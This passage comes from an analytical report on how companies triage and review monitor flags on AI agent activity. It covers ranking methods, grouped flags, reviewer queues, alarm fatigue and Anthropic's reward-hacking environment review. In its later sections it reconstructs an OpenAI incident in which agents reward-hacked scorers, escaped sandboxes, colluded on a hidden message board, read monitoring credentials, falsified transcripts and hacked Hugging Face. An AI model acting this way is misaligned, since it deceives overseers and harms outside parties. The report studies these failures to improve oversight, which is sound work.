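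Park and colleagues' experiment shows both this danger and the benefit of their formula. They built a set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by probability left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The results were almost bound to be close, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers and both rankings nearly reached that limit.

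The two rankings selected different errors. Ranking by probability selected about 43 errors that could be repaired from the available evidence, and ranking by review value selected about 102. After repair, 88.1% of wrong answers remained with the probability ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking. But the severity-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed was higher with the review-value ranking, at 66.8% compared with 54.9%. At this budget, the review-value ranking selected 93% of the altered numbers, which are easy to correct, and none of the claims that overstated their scope.

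Park and colleagues set the values for severity and ease of repair by hand and used fixed rules in place of human reviewers. When they substantially raised the assumed ease of repair, the advantage disappeared. The formula is a reasonable starting point for monitoring, but I would not use it to allocate the whole budget.

 Reserving part of it for the most severe flags, however hard they are to resolve, would guard against this kind of neglect.

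Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, also found that ranking methods performed almost equally well. Three small language models answered about 6,100 questions on company filings, and several methods ranked the answers for review. One asked the model whether its own answer was correct, and another combined this with the probabilities the model had given to its words. A third used a probe on the model's activations. A two-stage method used part of the review budget on answers the model was visibly unsure of and the rest on those with the most suspicious probe scores. The table gives the share of all errors caught when people review 20% of the answers. The ceiling is the largest share any method could catch, given the model's error rate.

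| Model | Ceiling | Asking the model | Combined signals | Probe | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 37% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 45% |

The probe clearly helped with two models and tied with the combined signals on Llama. The two-stage method's gains over the probe were too small to distinguish from chance. Relative to the ceiling, the probe did better on Llama (76%) than on Qwen (68%), although its 38% on Llama looks like its worst result.

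Here again, methods with similar totals can catch different errors. Wang calls an answer confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. On Llama, the probe caught 26% of the confident errors, while the two-stage method caught only 16%, even though its total was slightly higher. Users are least likely to notice confident errors. However, a probe trained on one set of financial questions usually did worse on another set than the model's own signals did.

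Nearly equal recall is a reason to check what each ranking selects. For a monitor, that means comparing recall separately for each kind of harm and level of severity.

### Grouping related flags

Even a good ranking treats each flag as a separate case. Flags from one account may come from a persistent user. Flags from one run (an agent's session and those of any sub-agents it started) may belong to one plan. Flags can also share a cause, such as a badly worded standing instruction that causes hundreds of agents to make the same mistake.

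Grouping by cause mainly saves work. If one instruction produces 2,000 of the day's 10,000 false flags, a reviewer can read a few, have somebody correct the instruction and close the rest. But a real case may look like the others and be closed with them. If one of the 2,000 is real, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it, so the reviewer should also open the most severe flags in the group.

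Grouping flags by account or run can reveal an event that would be missed if each flag were ranked separately. Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords, turns off a log, compresses a folder and connects to an unfamiliar address. Programmers do each of these things for ordinary reasons, so suppose each flag multiplies the odds of a real problem by only 30, compared with 900 for the flags in the example. Starting from odds of 1 to 99,999, one such flag raises the probability to only 0.03%, so it rightly goes near the bottom of the queue. Two flags in the same run raise the probability to 0.9%, three to 21% and four to 89%. If four reviewers each opened one of the flags, they could all close them on good grounds, and the company would miss the theft.

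This calculation assumes that the flags are independent evidence. If a routine backup would explain all four, the later ones add little. If each flag after the first only triples the odds, the probability after four flags is 0.8%. The designer of the grouping therefore has to ask whether one innocent explanation would account for all the flags.

Results from Pramod and colleagues support reading related steps together. Of the transcripts in which a harmful goal was split into parts, a monitor given one message at a time caught 78%, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Both flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. More context isn't always enough, however. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept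 track of accumulating suspicion caught the agent.

Automated triage can repeat the mistake of judging flags one by one. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several language models investigate security alerts from company networks. One model identifies the type of alert, others look up logins and user records, and another weighs the evidence and recommends acting on the alert or dismissing it. In the tests, the system kept no memory from one alert to the next.

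Some of its rules look up an account's history. One calls for action on a suspicious login after at least three recent alerts of the same type, and another counts recent activity only if it had a high risk score, so neither would connect four different weak alerts.

CORTEX's reported false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single model with the same tools and 29.8% for one without tools. CORTEX took about 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single model with tools and 28 for the one without. If a second stage kept 14.2% of the 10,000 false flags in the example, 1,420 would remain, not 100. However, Wei and colleagues describe the rate as covering alerts that the system wrongly called non-actionable. Taken literally, that description would make the rate a measure of missed attacks.

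The paper doesn't report recall separately either. For alerts that needed action, it reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 100%, so the results don't show how many attacks the system would dismiss.

A rule that counts flags has to allow for an account's volume, just as a limit on repeated blocks does. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an account with 1,000 harmless transcripts a day will get three or more false flags on about 8% of days, but an account with 20 will get that many on only about one day in 900,000. Three flags in a day on the low-volume account are therefore strong evidence of a real problem, unless they share a harmless cause.

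Finally, a group has to stay open to new flags after a reviewer has looked at it. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor that read whole conversations often raised its first flag too early. That flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in at most 17% of the harmful transcripts. Many early flags concerned preparatory steps, and a reviewer who opened one immediately might see nothing wrong and close the case. When another flag arrives from the same run, the system should reopen it and show the reviewer both flags together.

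## Reviewer capacity, waiting time and wrongly dismissed flags

Whatever order a company puts its flags in, people need time to read them, and waiting times rise steeply well before reviewers reach full load. Take a team that clears 50 flags a day on average. At ten minutes per flag, that is roughly one person's working day. In the simplest queueing model, with λ flags arriving each day and a capacity of μ,

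average review lag = 1 / (μ − λ) days.

The lag includes the review itself. The table converts it to hours for an eight-hour day.

| Flags arriving per day | Load | Average review lag | Average number of open flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 0.04 day (about 20 minutes) | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day (48 minutes) | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 day (about 1.6 hours) | 9 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |
| 60 | 120% | keeps growing | grows by 10 a day |

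A queue forms whenever several flags arrive close together or one takes unusually long to review, and the team can clear it only in the time left over from new flags. A team that can review 50 flags a day has time for ten queued flags when 40 new ones arrive, but for only one when 49 arrive.

If 60 flags arrive each day and reviewers can clear 50, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 300 after a month, which is six days of work. Hiring enough reviewers to clear 60 a day would stop the growth but would not reduce the existing backlog.

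The model assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a single reviewer takes them in order of arrival and never stops work, and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. For other distributions, the average wait before a review is the model's figure multiplied by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. The exponential distribution has c = 1. If every review took equally long, c would be 0 and the wait would be half as long. If most transcripts took a few minutes and a few took hours, c might be 2, and the average wait at 45 arrivals a day would rise from 0.18 to 0.45 day.

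Bursts of flags cause longer delays. Suppose a team can review 50 flags a day and normally receives 45. If a badly worded instruction sets off 200 extra flags in one morning, the team needs 40 days to catch up, because it has time for only five extra flags a day.

A team can become overloaded without noticing when flags arrive on nights and weekends, while nobody is reviewing. A team that clears 50 flags on each of five weekdays clears 250 a week. If agents run all week and produce 45 flags every day, 315 arrive, so a team that seems to be at 90% load is overloaded. If reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, a flag that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average for a reviewer to start work, even when the queue is empty. A flag that arrives on Friday evening waits up to 64 hours. Adding weekday reviewers doesn't shorten that wait, so severe flags need someone on call.

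Separate queues also lengthen the lag. If the company splits the team into two halves, each clearing 25 flags a day and receiving 22.5, the average lag doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 days, because one half may be idle while the other has a queue.

AI companies mostly avoid an endless queue by discarding flags before anyone reads them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The number of flags has grown about tenfold since February, and the share that people read has fallen from one in 500 to one in 2,000. Part of the increase in flags must come from wider coverage. Reading every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. The 50 that people read may wait only a short time, so a company's average wait for review means little unless the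 company also states how many flags it discarded first.

### What happens to the flags at the back

Suppose 5 of the 45 daily flags carry a "severe" mark and go to the front, although the reviewer finishes the current flag before opening one. Let R be the average time a new arrival has to wait for the reviewer to finish that flag, which is λ/μ², or 0.018 day. Let a be the share of capacity that severe flags take up (0.1) and b the share that all flags take up (0.9). Then, leaving out the review itself,

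- average wait with no priorities = R / (1 − b) = 0.18 day,
- average wait of severe flags = R / (1 − a) = 0.02 day,
- average wait of ordinary flags = R / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) = 0.20 day.

In an eight-hour day, severe flags wait about 10 minutes instead of 86, and ordinary ones wait 96. This is worthwhile because each of the 40 ordinary flags waits only ten minutes longer. The total waiting time stays the same.

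The trade-off gets worse if the detector marks too many flags as severe. If it marks 40 of the 45, those 40 wait 0.09 day on average and the other five wait 0.90 day.

At 90% load, a severe flag that the detector marks as ordinary waits 0.20 day, ten times as long as it should and slightly longer than it would with no priorities. That may be tolerable, but the delay becomes unacceptable when 60 flags arrive a day, five of them marked severe. Flags marked severe still wait about ten minutes, but reviewers clear only 45 ordinary flags a day, so the ordinary queue grows to 300 in a month. A severe flag that joins the back of that queue waits nearly a week. The company's figures for severe flags still show short waits because they include only the flags marked severe.

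Radiology departments have studied this problem because they use AI to move urgent scans up the reading list. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) warns that such software can delay patients whose condition it misses and patients with urgent conditions that no software looks for. Monitoring AI outputs has both problems. For example, a new kind of misuse probably starts at the back of the review queue because it has no severity rule yet.

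The benefit of triage depends heavily on staffing. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled several radiologists sharing a prioritised list and found that triage helps most when a department is busy and short of staff. Likewise, in the simple model, priority saves a severe flag about 77 minutes at 45 arrivals a day, but only about four minutes at 25. In the real department modelled in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would reduce the time saved to almost nothing. A company that depends on its severity marks to keep urgent waits short is therefore probably running its reviewers close to full load, when a wrong mark does the most harm.

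One safeguard is to have reviewers open a few ordinary flags at random every day. Another is an age limit that moves any flag to the front of the queue after, say, two days. The age limit works only while the team keeps up, because nearly every ordinary flag reaches the limit when the team is overloaded.

### Judgement after many false alarms

A reviewer who receives a flag in time can still judge it wrongly. Computer security is the closest comparison, because staff in a security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's network) spend much of their day dismissing alarms. The best-known failure happened at the US retailer Target in 2013. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how a new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware that was stealing customers' card data. A team in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis,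 where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware itself, but security staff had switched that function off.

For "99% False Positives", Alahmadi and her co-authors surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff in seven security operations centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the false positives were "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

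This study looked at what staff think, so it can't show how many attacks they miss because of fatigue, but it does explain why dismissing alarms becomes a habit. Some centres also judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. By contrast, analysts in firms that monitor other companies' networks feel pressure to pass on doubtful alarms to be safe.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested the judgement of 12 analysts on six cases from their own centre, two of them real threats. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. They classified 60 of 72 cases correctly but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those. In one case, 11 of the 12 recognised a false alarm, but only one could say why it was false. On the real threats, they gave the wrong verdict in four of 24 judgements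 and no verdict in one. Several later complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it had been available to them.

Real threats made up a third of those cases, far more than in daily work, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When half of the searches included a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that nothing was there.

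Experts show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier. Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, but knowing about the experiment probably doesn't explain the lower miss rate, because people would normally take more care with a scan they believe belongs to a real patient.

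The effect may be stronger for even rarer items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a search game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The relevant rate for a reviewer is the queue's precision, the share of its flags that are real. In the earlier example, this was 0.9% after the first stage, close to Wolfe's rare condition, and 45% after the second, close to his common one. If his miss rates applied, people reading all the first-stage flags would recognise 63 of the 90 real ones, while people reading only the flags left after the second stage would recognise 75 of 81. The second stage would discard nine real flags, but reviewers would still recognise 12 more and have far fewer flags to read.

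Those miss rates almost certainly don't carry over unchanged to transcript review. A search picture takes seconds to check, whereas a transcript takes minutes, and the reviewer usually knows from the flag which passage to read. Reviewers more often have trouble deciding whether the user permitted an action than spotting it. The change in people's standard of evidence does seem likely to carry over. After a hundred harmless flags, a reviewer will probably accept an innocent explanation more readily.

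### Evidence from people who oversee agents

Recent studies have found weaknesses in how people review the actions of AI agents. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, paid testers became much less likely to reject a dangerous command as the session went on. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear.

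*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that, because of reviewer fatigue, a system that sends a person every doubtful action can be less safe than one that sends fewer. Each extra request makes a careless approval more likely, so the best threshold escalates only some doubtful actions.

Fatigue doesn't fully explain missed problems, because people also miss them when they have only a few things to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent whose code contained a defect that caused no visible error. They fixed it in 27.8% of cases in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 23 of the 71 cases, they checked only in general terms, for example by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects.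 A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a preprint, provides weaker evidence. Ten volunteers judged from text alone whether AI systems had followed instructions about how to work, and their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was deliberately hard, but reviewers face a similar one when a transcript contains the agent's account of its work and no record of the work itself.

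None of these studies followed professional reviewers through weeks of recorded transcripts at a realistic base rate. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved between rounds, which is some reason to expect that professionals would do better than first-time participants.

### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic has described a case of overloaded reviewers and wrong verdicts in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Each task's environment includes the scoring program and the tools the model may use. If the environment has a flaw, the model may learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

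The company had expanded its checks from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

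By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them and filter or fix their flaws. A person had to judge each flagged environment. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and the review process, and required a new certificate for every repaired environment. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repair.

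A freeze cuts arrivals to nearly zero. The team with a backlog of 300 would clear it in six days if nothing new arrived, but would need 30 days if arrivals only fell to 40 a day. A company can freeze its own training environments, but hardly its customers' traffic. If arrivals returned to 60 a day after the freeze and capacity stayed the same, the backlog would be back within a month, so the new review process matters more than the pause.

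Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. It doesn't say how many flags were wrongly dismissed or how it found out. More than a tenth of the mix had problems, so reviewers probably didn't miss them because they were rare. Time pressure and loose criteria seem more plausible causes, and the company says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. It also wants to make its flags more precise, which suggests that reviewers saw many false ones.

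To learn what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, while the production models did nothing comparable. The training contained a far higher concentration of flaws than a few wrong dismissals would produce, so the experiment shows the direction of the harm but can't be used to estimate its size.

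### Remedies and what they cost

Requiring a written reason for each dismissal lets someone else check it. But the analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues often reached the right verdict and gave a useless reason, such as a copy of the alarm's own text. A better form would ask for the specific fact that justifies the dismissal, such as the message in which the user permitted the deletion. If writing the reason adds one minute to a ten-minute review, the team's capacity falls from 50 flags a day to about 45.5, and with 45 flags arriving each day, the average lag rises from 0.2 to 2.2 days. Anthropic's stricter criteria will probably have a similar effect unless it adds reviewers or reduces false flags.

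Second readers take up even more reviewer time. Reading just the five severe flags twice would bring the load to exactly 50 a day, and the queue would never reach a stable length. Reviewers have time to recheck two dismissed flags a day, which would raise the lag to a third of a day.

The number of missed cases also depends on who makes the final decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI system or another radiologist. They saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. They caught 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reading had missed but dismissed 13 that it had found, a net gain of seven. A second reviewer of transcripts should therefore be able to reopen a case alone but should need a colleague's agreement to close a severe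 one, although this will produce more false alarms.

Rotation has less evidence behind it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which is an argument for short shifts and varied work. In the experiments summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, slowing people down did not help on its own. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, although they also increased false alarms. This benefit is one reason to plant test cases in the queue. Rotating reviewers too often makes benign triggers harder to recognise, because reviewers need to know what is normal for a team or customer.

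Automatic reopening helps correct wrong dismissals without slowing down every review. When a similar flag arrives, the system returns the dismissed one to the queue, preferably for a different reviewer. But benign triggers recur constantly, so reopening on every resemblance would bring back most of the false alarms. The rule could require that the new flag be more severe, or that the stated reason for the dismissal not apply to it. If a reviewer later confirms that a dismissed flag was real, the system should reopen every other dismissal that rested on the same reason. Written reasons are most useful here, because without them nobody can find those dismissals.

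Model assistance is the only remedy that adds much capacity. If a model's summary cuts review time by a quarter, the same team can clear about 67 flags a day, and with 60 arriving daily, the average lag is 0.15 day instead of a growing backlog. But reviewers may simply accept the model's assessment. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume of AI output pushes people either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the review to more AI agents.

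The radiologists in the study by Sossavi and colleagues did not generally defer to the AI. For equally wrong first readings, their odds of correcting the AI were about twice their odds of correcting a colleague. They also corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. But most of their corrections to the AI removed false alarms. Human first readers found 84.3% of cancers on average, and the second reading raised that to 90.7%. When the AI read first, the share rose only from 83.6% to 85.2%. Some of this difference may be chance, but it fits a plausible habit of checking what the AI has marked and looking less carefully at the rest.

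A reviewer reading a transcript may therefore reject a model's exaggerated accusation and still overlook a step that the model's summary left out. The company can have reviewers record their own verdict on the original passage before they see the model's, at least for severe flags and a random sample of the others. This loses some of the time the model saves, but it shows how often reviewers and the model disagree. If reviewers who see the model's verdict first almost never disagree with it, while those who judge first often do, the first group is not really checking the verdict.

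## Deciding whether to stop: the alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

After confirming that a flag is real, a reviewer must choose whether to stop the activity, let it continue or pass the decision to someone else. OpenAI has documented a case in which its staff faced this choice several times. In July 2026, agents in one of its security tests escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen signs of trouble on three occasions before the intrusion, the first more than six weeks earlier.

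OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Its timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), lets readers compare what staff knew at each point with what they decided.

### The signals before the intrusion

The agents worked in sandboxes without open access to the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's network that had limited internet access. In most training runs and tests, OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately from one another.

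On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team blocked the access or whom it told.

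On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

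The agents carried on for another week. On 29 June they ran their own code on the server for the first time, and late on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. The outage led to a second investigation the next day, which found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the server. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server with the known weakness blocked. They also reported the flaw to the server's developer. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

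| Date | What staff saw | What they decided | Time left before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Not published | About 46 days |
| 27 June | A scan of the network, traced to agents with a message board | No need to stop the evaluation | About 14 days |
| 5 July | An outage and a takeover of the package server | Repair the server, then resume | About 5 days |

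The repair held for about two days. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again through a different weakness at 00:06 on 8 July. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did over the following days. Two of them work at METR and one at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into giving them a pass. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

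### How long detection and response took

The agents first obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production machines at 04:38 on 11 July. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it without OpenAI's help and announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

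The decisive alert at OpenAI came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool noticed unusual use of internal accounts connected with the package server.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First data taken from Hugging Face (11 July, 04:38) to the alert (19 July, 12:03) | 8 days 7 hours |
| The alert to the first attempts to stop runs (19 July, 17:37) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's announcement (16 July) to OpenAI's discovery of the link (20 July) | 4 days |

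Detection lag therefore makes up about 97% of the 205 hours between the first theft of data and the first stop. Even this figure makes the monitoring look better than it was, because the alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the intrusion only from Hugging Face.

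According to the August report, OpenAI's security team discovered the Hugging Face intrusion by working back from other activity, which it found six days after the intrusion had ended. In its first public account, from 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the team had discovered "this anomalous activity" internally, which a reader could easily take to mean the intrusion itself.

That took until 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, so each company already had part of the evidence.

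The timeline doesn't show when staff judged the alert of 19 July to be real, so it is impossible to divide the 5 hours 34 minutes into review lag and response lag. Some of that time must have gone into working out which of many research runs had caused the alert. Meanwhile, the agents went further into OpenAI's systems:

- After 2 hours 40 minutes, they were reading stored secrets, 956 in all, which included credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
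- After just under 4 hours, they had full control of the machine underneath the package server.
- After 4 hours 45 minutes, they created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

OpenAI did not stop all the runs at once. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but that it then found another copy in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A company that measures its response lag should therefore record both when it stopped the first run and when it stopped the last.

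### Why the early signals did not lead to a lasting stop

OpenAI doesn't explain why its on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. The most likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alarm about hacking seemed to have an innocent explanation. Security analysts dismiss similar alarms, called benign triggers, every day.

The test was legitimate, but the agents' activity was not. The test gave agents software to attack, and the package server was not one of the targets. Responders had also established that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network, so the isolation had already failed. The test explained this activity but did not permit it, so the responders' conclusion would have depended on which of the two they asked about.

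The decision to resume on 7 July had another cause. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. It mentions the team that had seen both the board and the internet access in May. But the company's incident responders of 27 June had also identified the board, only eight days before the new investigation, and that knowledge still didn't reach the leaders of the July response.

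Without it, the takeover looked like a software fault, and the leaders treated it as one. They repaired the server by rebuilding it, which happened to erase the message board. But the agents that found the next way out came from a model trained while such methods were working. OpenAI's later review showed that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind that model, and sometimes earned rewards for it. A leader who knew that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for six weeks would have had good reason to expect them to try again.

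A shared incident record that people could search by system would have helped. Anyone investigating the package server on 5 July could then have found the alert of 27 June and, if the team had entered it, the observation from May. As with grouped flags, a new event on the same system should reopen the old case.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts between 8 and 19 July, although hundreds of agents were attacking another company. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on the coding agents its staff use, and said in March that it left less than 0.1% of that traffic unmonitored. It gave much less attention to research runs. High coverage of one kind of traffic can make a company's overall monitoring look better than it is, especially if the other kind includes tests with weaker safeguards.

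OpenAI could also have predicted which of these runs most needed watching. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one they had solved. If the company had been able to monitor only about a fifth of the test, the unsolved tasks would have been the obvious choice.

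Press accounts of the incident differ over what failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. Both criticisms are fair. The first applies to the period up to 7 July, when people received alerts but responded too weakly, and the second to the intrusion itself, for which OpenAI reports no alert that anyone could have responded to.

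The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, and the company's failure was largely that the knowledge stayed within that team. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Would the current monitor have caught it?

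OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to research runs. The company says that the current system, had it been running at the time, would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A page is an urgent notification that a named person must answer at once.

The timeline leaves enough room for this to be true.

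| Event | Hours before the first data left Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet again | 77 |
| Agents set up the new message board | 61 |
| Agents run code in an application at Modal, a cloud company | 44 |
| Agents find and share working Hugging Face credentials | 19 |

OpenAI doesn't say which event would have caused the page, or when it considers Hugging Face to have been breached. If the breach began with the first theft of data, a page triggered by the discovery of the credentials would have come too late, and the monitor would have had to react to something earlier. If the breach began about 11 hours after that theft, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, the same page would have come early enough.

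The claim also applies only to Hugging Face. The agents also broke into an application at Modal that belonged to one of Modal's customers, another outside party. A page 25 hours before the first theft of data from Hugging Face would have come 19 hours after that break-in.

A monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents were open in their reasoning and there were many of them. One agent wrote that they were attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor that read a random 5% of sessions, and recognised what it read, would have had a 92% chance of catching at least one of those 50.

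Some transcripts were partly false, which makes this less certain. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, for example by making one command appear in place of another, though all the cases they saw were small. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but OpenAI should explain the difference, because a reviewer that relied on a falsified command could clear a dangerous session. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would still have had useful evidence.

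A more serious weakness of OpenAI's claim is that it rests on hindsight. To investigate the incident, the company tuned a monitor to find the kinds of behavior that had occurred in it. OpenAI doesn't say whether its current monitor includes these improvements. If it does, its results on the July transcripts are weak evidence of how well it would detect other incidents. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning.

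The claim is also incomplete without the number of false alarms. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. With 20,000 sessions and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the security team would have been paged for 20 false alarms along with the real one. The rate could easily be higher in a hacking test, where nearly every transcript contains attempts to break into software.

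No outsider has checked the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their assignment did not cover its contents or the planned remedies. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the early alerts and the response. Outsiders could test the claim if OpenAI published the exact time of the simulated page, the passage that triggered it and how many other pages the same monitor would have sent that week.

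Even a perfectly timed page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, but the people who received it investigated, found the message board and let the test continue. If staff had responded to the new page as they did to the alert of 19 July, when they began stopping runs in under six hours, a day's warning would have been more than enough.

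### Pausing by default

OpenAI's new rules are meant to make that response more likely. Its reasoning monitors now feed a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages people at any hour, and they may end the experiments involved.

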